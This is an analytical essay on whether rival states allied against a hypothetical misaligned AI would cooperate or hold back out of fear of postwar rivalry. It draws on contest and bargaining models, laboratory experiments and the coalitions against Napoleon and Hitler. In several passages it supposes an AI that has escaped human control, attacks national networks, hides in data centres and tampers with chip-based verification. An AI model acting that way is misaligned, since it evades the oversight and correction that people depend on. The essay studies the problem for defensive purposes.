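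Rivals often ally. Research by Zeigler found that roughly 75% of rebel alliances in civil wars joined groups that had fought each other or held opposing ideologies. Such alliances also made a return to civil war more likely. The 75% figure shows that hostility does not prevent alliances, but not that hostile allies fight harder.

An intelligent enemy might discourage free-riding even among allies who trust each other. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, compare an attacker that chooses its targets with a natural threat. If the attacker can see who has set up defences, anyone without them becomes an obvious target, which can, depending on the details, make players more likely to defend jointly. A misaligned AI that attacked the least protected networks could have this effect if each ally suffered for its own neglect. But if the AI could use one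 country's networks to attack another, much of the harm from an ally's carelessness would fall on its partner.

More arms might not even help in such a war if they are powerful AI systems that each ally has built in haste and hidden from the other. Unlike tanks, these systems could turn against the allies that built them, because some could be misaligned too or the enemy could take them over.

### Uniting against a stronger enemy

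A greater danger should make unity more valuable, but only if unity would improve the chance of winning. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models this problem. The enemy in the model is a movement of companies and supporters who want AI to replace people in most work, not a rogue AI. The movement's opponents are people AI has already displaced and people it will displace later, and the second group may not want to help the first. Applying the model to states at war with a misaligned AI takes it well beyond that setting.

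The two sides fight a series of battles. The enemy has *s* times the total strength of the human side, which consists of *m* equal blocs. Only one bloc fights at a time, and its chance of winning a battle equals its share of the strength present. Against a single united enemy, the human side's chance of winning the whole war is

(1 − (*sm*)^*m*)/(1 − (*sm*)^(*m*+1)),

or *m*/(*m* + 1) in the special case where *sm* = 1.

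If humans and their enemy are equally strong, a united human side wins half the time. If the humans are split into two blocs, the enemy is twice as strong as the bloc it meets, so the first bloc wins only one battle in three. A win there ends the war. If the first bloc loses, the second must fight, and a win then only returns the front to where it started. The humans' overall chance of winning is 43% with two blocs and about 33% with three.

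Napoleon's campaign in Italy in 1796–97, one of the historical examples that Park and Tegmark use, followed this pattern. He had 38,000 troops against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. He got between the two allied armies, forced Piedmont to surrender and then defeated Austria.

The benefit of uniting two blocs depends on how strong the enemy is.

| Strength of the enemy relative to the human side | Chance of winning as one bloc | Chance of winning as two blocs | Gain from uniting |
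|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 86% | −6 points |
| Equal | 50% | 43% | 7 points |
| Double | 33% | 24% | 10 points |
| Tenfold | 9% | 5% | 4 points |

In this model, uniting adds the most percentage points to the human side's chance of survival when the enemy is about twice as strong. Against a much stronger enemy, uniting nearly doubles the chance of survival but adds few points, because the chance is low either way. Against an enemy less than half as strong as the human side, division is better, because the enemy has to win more battles to defeat two blocs than one.

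Each member also gives something up to unite, whether or not the side wins. Every member has to agree, and a member agrees only if the gain in the chance of winning, multiplied by the benefit of victory, exceeds what it gives up. At equal strength, victory must be worth at least 14 times what a member gives up. At double strength it must be worth at least 10.5 times as much, and at tenfold strength about 24 times.

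Rivalry after victory would count as a smaller benefit from winning. An ally that values victory at 15 times what it gives up by uniting will unite against an enemy of equal or double strength, but not against one ten times as strong. If it expects to lose half of the benefit in a later fight with its partner, victory is worth only 7.5 times what it gives up, and it will refuse to unite in all three cases.

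If most of the benefit of victory is survival, as in the extended contest model, a later fight over the spoils reduces that benefit only a little. The allies could then accept unity even for a gain of four points, but each would have to believe that its own sacrifice produced that gain. Park and Tegmark describe two mistaken beliefs that would prevent unity. Defeatists overestimate the enemy so much that they expect to lose whatever they do, and complacent members underestimate it so much that they expect to win without uniting. An alliance against a misaligned AI might suffer from defeatism at the start of the war and complacency near the end, when the AI seemed almost beaten and each ally had begun to see its partner as the greater danger.

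## The case that allies can settle the division beforehand

Allies who expect to fear each other after victory could try to agree on what each will get afterward while they still need each other. If the agreement holds, victory keeps its full value, and neither ally has a reason to save its strength for a later conflict or hide what it knows.

An ally has more leverage during the war, while its help is still needed, than afterwards. If the United States needs China to switch off infected data centres, China can ask for guarantees in return. But once the AI is defeated, the stronger ally must keep its promises to a partner it no longer needs.

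### How a victor can restrain itself

According to Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000), a state that comes out of a major war far stronger than the others can dominate them, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince the weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

Ikenberry argues that the leading state can settle the division beforehand by binding itself and the others to shared institutions. It gives up some freedom to use its power now, and in return the others commit to an order that suits it and may outlast its lead. He compares the result to a constitution, which limits "the returns to power". Under a working constitution, a party that loses an election accepts the result because its losses are limited and it can win next time. An ally that expected the same protection after a war would have less to fear from its partner's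 lead.

Ikenberry argues that two conditions make the restraint more believable. Democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states, partly because outsiders can see their decisions being made and argue against them. A very large gap in power also helps, because the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and the weaker states badly want protection from the leader.

Ikenberry's best case is the order that the United States built between 1944 and 1951, which included the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic institutions and NATO. The Soviet threat also held the Western members together, so their cooperation during the Cold War is weak evidence for his theory. He therefore relies on the fact that the United States, western Europe and Japan stayed on good terms after the Soviet Union collapsed. A sceptical review, The National Interest's *Pushing Restraint*, finds his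 claim about binding institutions hard to dispute but doubts that it is very informative.

An alliance between the United States and China would meet neither condition well. China is not a democracy, and the two powers are much closer in strength than the United States and its partners were in 1945. The Soviet Union, the wartime ally that most resembled a future rival, stayed outside the Western order, and the promises it exchanged with the other Allies at Yalta did not prevent the Cold War.

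### Why a lasting agreement is hard to reach

Allies have to choose an agreement before they can keep one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favors a different one. They then have to keep the deal, although each could gain for a while by cheating.

Consider the second stage first. Suppose a state receives *z* a year from the deal, *a* a year while it cheats unnoticed, and loses *c* a year once cooperation has collapsed. Let *r* be the rate at which it discounts the future and *L* the time its partner takes to detect cheating and respond. If the partner then stops cooperating for good, the state will keep the deal when

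*rL* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

Suppose the deal is worth 1 a year in total, with *a* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%. A state that receives half will keep the deal if its partner would catch it cheating within about 6.9 years. If it receives only a fifth, the limit falls to 4.3 years, so lopsided deals are harder to enforce. At a discount rate of 2%, the limit for the even deal rises to about 35 years, because the state places more value on the future cooperation it would lose.

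Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining, because the more a state cares about the future, the more it gains from holding out for the better deal. In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses five times as much per year without a deal as it would gain by getting the better one. At a discount rate of 10%, the states settle within a year about 63% of the time if they bargain in the slowest way the model allows. At 2%, by the same formula, the chance of settling within a year falls to 18%, and the average delay rises from one year to five.

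A settlement after the defeat of a misaligned AI might decide who controls the most powerful technology for generations, which would give both sides good reason to hold out. But the war also makes delay more harmful, which gives them reason to settle sooner. If having no deal does ten times as much harm as in the example, the average delay at a 2% discount rate falls from five years to six months, though even that may be longer than the allies have.

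In Fearon's model, states can choose between only two deals. If they could also propose any deal in between, and each knew the least the other would accept, they might agree at once. Long delays can return when each side hides that minimum, as governments usually do.

He also expects states to bargain seriously only over deals they think they can enforce. Otherwise they may sign something vague or not bargain at all. A vague promise could therefore be a sign that neither ally expects a precise one to last.

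### A promise that one side will soon be able to break

A fair division may fail even if both allies want it and hide nothing from each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, attributes such failures to large, rapid shifts in power.

Suppose A and B have just defeated a misaligned AI and have promised to split spoils worth 100 evenly. They are equally strong, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of the spoils. Each would expect 40 from war, half of the remaining 80, so both prefer the promised 50.

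Now suppose that A is building AI systems that will raise its chance of winning a war to 80% within a year. A could then expect 64 from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 50, and B could keep at most 36 without a war. B foresees this and expects 40 if it attacks immediately, so it attacks.

A would much rather give B 50 than fight, but it can't prove today that it will still be willing to do so in a year. Handing over some of the spoils early doesn't fully solve the problem. If the two discount the future at 5% a year, the first year's spoils are worth 5 of the 100. Even if A gives B all of them, B can count on only 36% of the remaining 95, for a total of 39.2.

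The table shows how the outcome depends on the size of the shift, leaving aside what B receives in the first year.

| A's later chance of winning a war | What A would then expect from war | Most B keeps of its promised 50 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 | The promise holds |
| 60% | 48 | 50 | The promise holds |
| 70% | 56 | 44 | A demands more and B gives way |
| 80% | 64 | 36 | B attacks before A grows stronger |

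Under Powell's condition, patient players go to war if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the spoils that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the spoils, the condition is met when the shift exceeds 25 percentage points.

What the allies expect to happen after victory affects their chance of beating the AI. In the basic contest model, with C also valuing victory at 100, allies who trust the even split win 33% of the time. If they foresee that B will attack, each values victory at 40 and they win 29% of the time. If they foresee the peaceful change to 56 for A and 44 for B, they win 36% of the time, slightly more than with an even split, because A has more to gain and does all the fighting. This would not help against an AI that survived in B's data centres, where A could not do B's share of the work.

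A promise can fail even if power does not shift over time. If whichever side strikes first wins 65% of the time, it can expect 52 from a surprise attack, more than the promised 50. An ally that has switched off its defences or opened its networks to its partner faces this danger. Dividing the spoils can also shift power, if what one side hands over makes the other much stronger. Powell's examples are strategic places such as the Golan Heights, but a set of advanced AI models could have the same effect.

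A slower shift leaves more time for compensation. At a 5% discount rate, the first ten years of spoils are worth about 40% of the total. If A's advantage took ten years to arrive, A could give B a generous share of the spoils in the meantime to make up for B's smaller share later.

The political scientist Dustin Tingley finds that when one side's bargaining strength is about to grow, a greater chance of continued dealings makes war more likely, because the side that will lose strength has more future bargaining to worry about. So the expectation of a long relationship can undermine an agreement between powers whose relative strength is changing, even though it helps to enforce one when their strength is stable.

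### What the allies against Napoleon settled, and what they left open

The powers that defeated Napoleon in 1814 tried to settle the postwar order in advance and partly succeeded. Their hardest dispute was over the Duchy of Warsaw, a Polish state Napoleon had created largely from land once held by Prussia and Austria. Tsar Alexander of Russia wanted it. Prussia wanted the neighbouring kingdom of Saxony, whose king had remained Napoleon's ally too long.

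In their treaties of 1813, the allies promised to restore Prussia and Austria to roughly their size in 1805, before their worst defeats. They promised only a joint decision and an "amicable arrangement" on the Duchy of Warsaw. Charles Webster's history, *Congress of Vienna*, describes these treaties as deliberately vague on most points. The promises were hard to combine, because if Russia kept Prussia's former Polish lands, Prussia could regain its old size only by taking land elsewhere, and Saxony was the obvious place.

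Disputes about the postwar order also threatened the war effort. In January 1814 the Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, said that his army would not march unless Alexander gave up a plan to put Bernadotte, a French marshal who had become heir to the Swedish throne, on the throne of France. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, persuaded Metternich to continue. Webster recounts that Castlereagh hoped to settle all the allies' differences at once and present Napoleon with a complete plan for Europe, but the work took eighteen months.

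The allies agreed much more easily about the enemy. By the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March 1814, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace. Cannon, in *Chaumont, treaty of*, explains that Castlereagh feared Napoleon would split the coalition by making peace with one of the eastern powers. The text in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, shows how the four tried to make their promises hold:

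- Britain would pay the other three £5 million for 1814 in monthly instalments, so an ally that left the war early would put the rest of its money at risk.
- Each power could send officers to the others' armies to report on operations.
- If France attacked any of them after the peace, each of the others would send 60,000 men. This promise would last for twenty years.
- Britain would pay two extra months of subsidy to Austria and Prussia, and four to Russia, to get their troops home.

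The allies had also reached some decisions about territory by the time of Chaumont. Lumen Learning's *The Balance of Power* lists a confederated Germany, a larger Netherlands and the return of Spain's Bourbon kings. But the published treaty contains nothing about Poland or Saxony, and its promises of defence cover only attacks by France, not attacks by one ally on another.

Paris fell at the end of March, and the victors were soon divided over the unsettled question. At the Congress of Vienna that autumn, Russia backed Prussia's claim to Saxony in return for Prussian support over Poland. Britain and Austria objected. Austria moved troops into Galicia, on the Polish frontier, and Prussia threatened to take Saxony by force. On 3 January 1815, ten months after Chaumont, Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive alliance with France, their recent enemy. If Britain sent money instead of soldiers,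 it would pay £20 for each missing infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, the same rates it had agreed at Chaumont for defence against France.

The quarrel led governments to move troops and choose sides, but it probably did not bring them to the brink of war. The three signatories did not expect to fight, and the British cabinet had told Castlereagh to avoid a war. The signatories let news of the alliance leak. Alexander then accepted a smaller Polish kingdom, and by February Prussia had settled for part of Saxony.

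When Napoleon returned to France in March 1815, the four powers joined forces against him again. He tried and failed to divide them by sending out a copy of the secret treaty. A later agreement among the allies, printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, still relied on the terms of Chaumont for defence against France.

The allies therefore won without dividing the main spoils beforehand. Insisting on a complete settlement in 1813 might have broken up the coalition while Napoleon could still benefit. The four allies were most faithful to their promises against France, which they all still wanted to keep. Their conduct is much weaker evidence that a victor will honour a promised division once it no longer needs its partners. Allies who completely destroyed a misaligned AI would also have no returning enemy to reunite them, as Napoleon did when he came back from exile.

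Britain found a sounder way to secure what it wanted. It had captured French, Dutch and Danish colonies during the wars, and Castlereagh's instructions of December 1813 allowed him to return many of them only if France lost the port of Antwerp and the Dutch gained a defensible frontier. Britain could keep the colonies if these conditions were not met, so it did not have to trust the other powers to meet them.

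### Promises to share the gains from AI

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI are mostly about ordinary commercial success and were not written for allies at war. They can still be judged by who pays, when, and who could enforce payment after a victory.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. Signing early would cost little, because no company could be sure of earning so much. If one later did, the courts would enforce the contract.

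Such a contract might bind a company as long as its government remained able and willing to enforce it, but it would not bind the government itself. If the United States or China took control of its AI companies during the war, a foreign power could hardly expect to collect the money through that country's courts. Money would also be poor compensation for a state that feared military domination.

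In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to AI systems, and the financial proceeds. For an ally worried about a broken promise, these differ mainly in how easily the giver can take them back. A victor can stop paying dividends or cut off access to a model running on its own computers, but recovering chips already in the other country, or a copy of the model, would be much harder.

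Sharing chips and models before victory could therefore bind a victor better than a promise of money afterwards. It might also narrow the gap in power that makes promises break down in Powell's model. But each power would be arming its likely competitor, and every extra copy of a powerful model would give the misaligned AI another system to steal or corrupt. As a compromise, allies might exchange small amounts in stages, as Britain did with its subsidy, so that an ally that cheated would lose the next instalment.

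In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. It left the details to case-by-case agreements.

Under this clause of OpenAI's charter, the project that is behind gives up the race before anyone has won it, and the leading project promises nothing in return. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether its rival deserved help, and the charter named no outside body that could overrule it. Such a clause might reduce duplicated effort and dangerous haste between two companies, but it would do almost nothing to solve the hold-up problem between two states, because the state that helped would have no claim on the victor. To protect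 that state, the leader would have to promise something too, such as joint control of the resulting system.

### Using machines to check or enforce an agreement

Unenforced promises have a poor record in laboratory contests between allies, so an agreement over AI would probably need a way to detect cheating. Yonadav Shavit suggested one in 2023. Chips used for large training runs would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors could then examine a sample of the chips and check that the snapshots matched the record.

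In Fearon's terms, such checks shorten *L*, the time a cheat has before its partner responds. They could help allies verify that both had stopped training dangerous systems. The scheme's designers would have to limit what inspectors learned, since a close look at a rival's data centres could reveal military and commercial secrets, and they would have to account for chips that a country had never declared. In a war against a misaligned AI, the AI might also have tampered with the chips or with the software that checked them.

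Detection is useful only if the cheated side can still respond. The example's limit of 6.9 years assumes that a cheat will suffer once its partner stops cooperating. If a few months of secret training gave the cheat a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, its partner's response would no longer hurt it. Inspectors would have to find the violation within those months, and the other power would have to act on it immediately.

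AI systems might also enforce an agreement themselves. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep pursuing its original aims for millions of years. Allies could use one to guarantee a division of the spoils. Unlike a treaty, the institution could restrain a victor that changed its mind, as long as the institution was already stronger than either ally when the war ended.

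To build it, the allies would have to give enormous power to one AI system while fighting another that had escaped human control. Each ally would worry that the other had hidden a way to take over the new system, and a mistake in its design could be impossible to correct. They would also have to agree on its instructions first. If those instructions could never be changed, each side would have more reason to hold out for better terms than in an ordinary treaty negotiation, while the war continued.

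## Whether people hold back in experiments when they expect to fight an ally

According to the contest model, two allies will put far less effort into fighting an enemy if they are going to fight each other over the prize afterwards. Economists have tested this by paying students to play the game. Experimenters choose at random which allies will later become rivals, so they can compare the rivals' effort directly with that of allies who will stay at peace. This comparison is harder in real wars, where allies who expect to fight each other later also differ from other allies in many other ways.

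### One experiment, two results

Ke and colleagues ran this game at the University of Munich in 2010 with 240 students. Most of them played as ally A, ally B or the lone enemy C. They kept the same role for 12 rounds, and a computer matched them at random with other players each round. All three players simultaneously chose how many tokens to spend, up to 250. A wheel on the screen then picked the winning side, with each side's chance equal to its share of the total spending. The prize of 450 tokens was worth €10. In some sessions winning allies split it evenly, and in others they had to fight over it in a second contest of the same kind.

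In a draft from that year, expecting to fight each other made no significant difference to the allies' effort. In the last six rounds, allies who would share the prize each spent about 16.4% of its value, or 74 tokens, and allies who would fight over it each spent about 67 tokens. The model predicts averages of 25 and 9 tokens, respectively.

The prospect of a fight did affect some players. About 48% of the allies who would have to fight said afterwards that they had tried to spend less than their partner and benefit from the partner's effort, compared with about 32% of those who would share. The players who said this had spent less, so others must have made up much of the difference. Ke and colleagues suggested that players may have wanted to win for its own sake, or enjoyed the game and wanted to reach the second contest. Some may also have spent heavily to intimidate their partner before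 that contest. Only this last motive has an obvious counterpart among states.

The enemy, C, also behaved differently from the model, in which it spends less against allies who will fight each other. In the draft's experiment, C spent about 137 tokens against allies who would share and about 165 against allies who would fight, although the statistical evidence for this increase is weak. On these averages, the alliance's chance of winning falls from about 52% when the allies would share to about 45% when they would fight, and more than half of that fall comes from C's extra effort.

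In their 2013 article, Ke and colleagues reported the opposite result for allies, that expecting to fight each other reduces their joint effort. They also reported that former allies fight each other harder than strangers do, whereas in the draft both had fought about equally hard. Ke and colleagues still reported the original result in a working paper in January 2011, but reported the new one in a 2012 conference paper. They do not explain the change in the abstracts of these papers.

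According to a Max Planck Society press release (2012), *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, allies who would share the prize peacefully spent only half as much between them as the lone enemy did. In the 2010 draft, the two sides had spent about the same. A new statistical test on the old figures could hardly explain that difference, so the published result probably rests at least partly on new data. The two versions are easy to confuse because Queensland University of Technology's online archive offers the text of the 2010 draft under the 2013 citation.

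The published article deserves more weight, since it went through review and the same economists relied on its result in later work. But the reversal is a reason to be cautious about how strong or reliable the effect is. This experiment alone would be weak evidence for hold-up.

The draft also reports that, in the early rounds, players whose partner had spent heavily against C then spent more against that partner. They seem to have treated a hard-fighting ally as a dangerous opponent rather than as someone who had earned gentler treatment.

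### When the victors can choose peace

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) let each ally choose, after beating C, whether to split the prize or fight over it, a choice the victors in the previous experiment didn't have. If only one ally chose to fight, a fight followed nine times in ten. In this experiment, 282 students played 24 rounds.

Some allies could split the prize evenly. Others could only split it 70:30, and chance decided after the victory who would get the larger share. In two further versions with an even split, allies first had to state whether they intended to share or fight, though they didn't have to keep to what they stated. In one version only the experimenters saw these statements, and in the other all the players did.

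| Terms of the peaceful split | Allies who chose to fight | Victorious alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70:30 | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Even, after a private statement | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Even, after a public statement | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each in these fights, so an ally could expect to net only about 60 of the 450. Even the smaller share of a 70:30 split was worth 135. Yet allies offered the smaller share were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than allies offered half. They apparently minded getting less than their partner, the concern Waltz attributed to insecure states.

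The allies seem to have expected this. Each spent about 54 tokens against C under the even split and about 17 fewer under the 70:30 split. They did not yet know who would get the larger share, and the average share was the same under both rules. Some of the drop might come from a dislike of gambling, because the 70:30 rule made even a peaceful outcome uncertain. But the contest model predicts a drop of roughly this size from the fights alone. Given how often the allies fought and what it cost them, victory was worth about 185 tokens to each ally under the even split and 135 under the 70:30 split. With those values, the model predicts that effort would fall by about 37%, and it actually fell by about 31%.

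This is better evidence for hold-up than the first experiment. Allies spent about three times what the model predicts under either rule, but the model was nearly right about how much their spending changed between the rules.

Promises to share did not help. When all the players could see the statements, allies promised to share 89% of the time, but they then fought about as often, and spent about as much against C, as allies who had made no statements. Partners could learn very little from a promise that almost everyone made. In private, only 81% said they intended to share, so some of the public promises were probably insincere.

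Threats had a much larger effect. An ally whose partner publicly announced that it intended to fight spent about 31 fewer tokens against C, a drop of more than half from the usual 54. The announcement was believable because the speaker gained nothing by making it. If governments react the same way, a leader who talked openly about dominating the other power after the AI's defeat could damage the joint effort more than friendly declarations could repair.

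Allies who privately planned to fight their partner spent about 40 tokens more against C than those who privately planned to share. An aggressive partner may therefore be useful until the alliance wins. Ke and colleagues similarly found that an ally became about one percentage point more likely to choose a fight for every 10 tokens it had spent beyond its partner's contribution. Larger gaps in either direction also made the fights more intense. Ke and colleagues thought that the players who had spent more might have felt entitled to the prize or wanted to punish a partner who had done too little.

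In the contest model, free-riding and hold-up are separate problems. These results suggest that free-riding can cause hold-up, because an ally that leaves the work to its partner makes a later fight more likely, and expecting a fight reduces effort. A power that did most of the work against a misaligned AI, or lost the most data centres in the process, might feel entitled to more than an agreement promised it.

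### Help that a partner can turn against the giver

In both Munich experiments, an ally lost whatever it spent against C. An ally that shares technology or information runs a different risk, because its partner can later use them against it. In *Partners or rivals?*, Chao, Ho and colleagues (2019) studied this risk with 144 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

In their tournament, two pairs of partners competed. Each player could invest up to 20 units. The pair with the higher output, which depended on both partners' investments and on luck, shared a small prize. The two winners then competed with each other for a prize nine times as large, and each could improve their own chances by using a fraction of what their partner had invested. The experimenters set that fraction at zero, 10% or 90%.

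| Part of an investment that the partner could later use | Predicted investment | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16.6 |
| 10% | 20 | 14.2 |
| 90% | 0 | 9.7 |

Chao and colleagues concluded that future competition does little by itself to weaken cooperation, as long as partners can use little or none of the help they receive against the person who gave it. The experiment only partly supports this, because every player expected to compete with their partner and there was no comparison group that didn't. The second stage also cost the players nothing, unlike the allies' second fight in the contest model.

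The tournament clearly shows that people give less when their help will arm a future rival. Investment fell by about two fifths between the first and last rows of the table. By analogy, sharing a list of compromised military networks would belong near the 90% end. Allies might therefore be much more willing to attack the AI in their own data centres than to tell each other where it was hiding.

In a second experiment, 192 students chose for themselves whether to use a little or a lot of their partner's investment. Some could talk beforehand and agree to use only a little, but nothing enforced the agreement. Players who met a new partner every round used only a little 6% of the time without talks and 7% with them. Among players who kept the same partner for all ten rounds, this rate rose from 12% without talks to 36% with them, and average investment rose from 13.0 to 17.4.

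Informal agreements worked when a player who broke one would have to face the same partner again, which agrees with Fearon's model. A victor that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be more like a player in the last round.

Real allies may also have to draw on the same budget for the joint effort and the later fight. In *Cooperation and distributive conflict*, Bayer (2016) had pairs of people invest in a joint project and then compete for shares of the proceeds, with no outside enemy. When both stages drew on one budget, people invested less in the project if its returns were high. Bayer attributes this to people taking care not to leave themselves defenceless. The result fits Konrad and Morath's model of limited budgets.

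However, Bayer's other main finding was that people invested in the project even though, in theory, nobody should have invested at all. They ended up better off than the theory predicted when the project paid well, but when it paid badly, they wasted so much on the later contest that they would have done better never to cooperate. If people generally give too little thought to a later fight, they will cooperate more than the models predict. That hurt Bayer's participants when the project paid badly, but it would help an alliance in a war it had to win.

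### Whether an outsider binds a group

People also contribute more than theory predicts when they expect no later fight. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of experiments on contests between groups, found that members spend up to five times the predicted amount and free-ride much less than predicted. In one study, orange pickers produced 35% more when their group competed with another for a bonus.

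The most encouraging results for an alliance against AI come from contests in which a group does only as well as its least active member. Free-riding almost disappears, presumably because nobody can rely on a partner to make up for their lack of effort. A misaligned AI that could survive in either country's data centres would put the allies in a similar position. But the members of each group in these contests were going to share the prize equally, so they had no reason to fear one another.

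Sheremeta discusses several explanations for the high effort, including loyalty to the group and a love of winning. Of these two, only loyalty might restrain allies after victory. An experiment in *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (2025) separated them by replacing some players' live teammates or opponents with the recorded choices of earlier participants. Overall, this did not change how much people spent, which is hard to explain if loyalty to live teammates was the main motive.

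How an alliance comes about may also matter. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, found that allies who chose to join forces spent more than allies the experimenters had put together. But the players inclined to spend the most preferred to fight alone. When they had to join an alliance, they spent even more and their partners spent less. The power with the strongest AI might also be reluctant to join an alliance if it expected to do most of the work.

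*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961), by Muzafer Sherif and colleagues, describes the best-known study of hostile groups that came together, which took place at a boys' summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. The researchers divided 22 boys into two groups and had them compete in a series of contests for prizes, which soon led to insults and raids on each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not help. The hostility faded only after the researchers gave the groups problems that neither could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply.

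In an earlier camp, Sherif had reduced hostility between two groups by having them play together against an outside team. He decided against this method in Oklahoma because it would only have replaced a small conflict with a larger one. Results from both camps suggest that a shared task can overcome existing hostility, at least among children. They provide little evidence about expected rivalry, because solving the shared problems did not give the boys a prize to fight over.

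In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray tested whether machines could serve as the outsider. Across six studies with about 3,300 participants, they found that people who had been thinking about robot workers expressed less prejudice against other races and religions. In a simulated company, these people also set more equal wages for members of different groups. The researchers favoured the explanation that robots make people more aware of what all humans have in common.

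Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found the reverse in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, another set of studies published the same year. People who worried more about automation were more hostile to immigrants. Unlike the robot studies, these concerned a specific group whom people may see as competitors for the remaining jobs, which is close to how an ally would see its partner. Thinking about machines may therefore make strangers seem more alike without making a rival seem less threatening.

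### What students playing for ten euros can show about states

The students in the first Munich experiment earned an average of €14 for about an hour, and those in the second earned €25 for an hour and a half. Effort roughly doubled when Ke and colleagues doubled the prize in some sessions of the first experiment, but even the larger prize was only €20.

The lack of a threat to survival limits these experiments more than the size of the prize does, because the allies lost only money when C won. The experiments test the argument that rivalry over the spoils weakens an alliance, but not the reply that survival would matter far more than the spoils. A closer test would make both allies lose, say, ten times the prize whenever C won, and compare how much allies hold back when they expect to share the prize and when they expect to fight over it. If the survival argument is right, that difference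 should almost disappear.

Students may also hold back less than governments would. A student playing for €10 may value the fun of winning as much as the money, but fun would hardly influence a government deciding who will control the world's most powerful technology. Governments also employ people to plan for the next rival, so they are less likely than students to overlook the later fight. On the other hand, governments have a shared history and reputations to protect, which may make them hold back less than students who never learn each other's names.

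For these reasons, the direction of the laboratory results is more likely to apply to states than their size is. Sheremeta reached a similar view of group contests in general, concluding that the theory is usually wrong about how much people will spend but mostly right about what makes them spend more or less. We can reasonably expect an unequal division or an openly hostile partner to reduce a state's effort too, but we have no good reason to expect a reduction of 31%.

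The enemy in these games was also a student. In *Fight Alone or Together?*, Ke (2013) found that lone players facing a pair of allies often cut their effort sharply or gave up, even when only one of the allies would end up with the prize. She attributed this to the human need to belong, which puts a person at a disadvantage when everyone else is in a group. Allies cannot count on a misaligned AI to reduce its effort in the same way.

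## Whether expected rivalry weakened the alliance against Hitler

The alliance against Nazi Germany is a harder test of the theory than a laboratory game, because its members feared defeat as well as one another. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, less than two years after the two countries had divided Poland. The attack made the Soviet Union an ally of Britain, and the United States joined them in December. They defeated Germany in May 1945, and by 1947 the Cold War had begun.

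Expected rivalry weakened the war effort only if an ally did less against Germany, or chose a less useful way to fight, because it expected its partners to become rivals. The allies' break after the war does not prove that this happened. In most of the disputed episodes, the ally also had an ordinary military reason for what it did.

### The second front and Lend-Lease

From 1941 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, demanded a second front, a landing in western Europe that would draw German troops away from his own. In August 1942 he protested that Britain and the United States would not invade that year. According to the Library of Congress's *A Memo From Stalin*, they had judged a landing militarily unsound and chose to invade North Africa instead. In 1943 Stalin, in *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, counted about 200 German divisions facing his troops, and as many as 30 from Germany's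 allies. When his partners postponed the landing again, he warned Roosevelt of "grave consequences". Allied troops landed in Normandy in June 1944.

Soviet officials suspected that the West was letting Germany and the Soviet Union wear each other out, and some people in the West did hope for this. *History of Anglo Soviet Relations 1943 1950* (1958) quotes a September 1941 speech by Jack Tanner, a British trade union leader. Tanner accused John Moore-Brabazon, the minister of aircraft production, of hoping that the German and Soviet armies would destroy each other and leave Britain the dominant power in Europe. The queen in Konrad and Morath's example has the same plan when she lets her rival fight the army of the dead alone. Moore-Brabazon lost his post early in 1942. His reported remark shows that the motive existed in the British government, but not that it decided the date of the invasion.

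Shortages explain the date of the Normandy invasion better than expected rivalry does. In 1942 the United States had few trained divisions in Britain, and for most of the year German submarines sank ships faster than the Allies could build them. That August the Allies raided the French port of Dieppe with about 6,000 men and lost more than half of them. Landing craft were still scarce in 1944, and commanders moved the invasion from May to June partly to get another month's production.

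Britain's preference for fighting in the Mediterranean is harder to judge, because Churchill feared heavy losses in France but Britain also had imperial interests along the Mediterranean route to India. American officers had been suspicious from the start. In January 1941, before talks with the British, two of them wrote in joint instructions, quoted by Ke and colleagues, "Never absent from British minds are their postwar interests". They advised the United States to protect its own "eventual interests" too.

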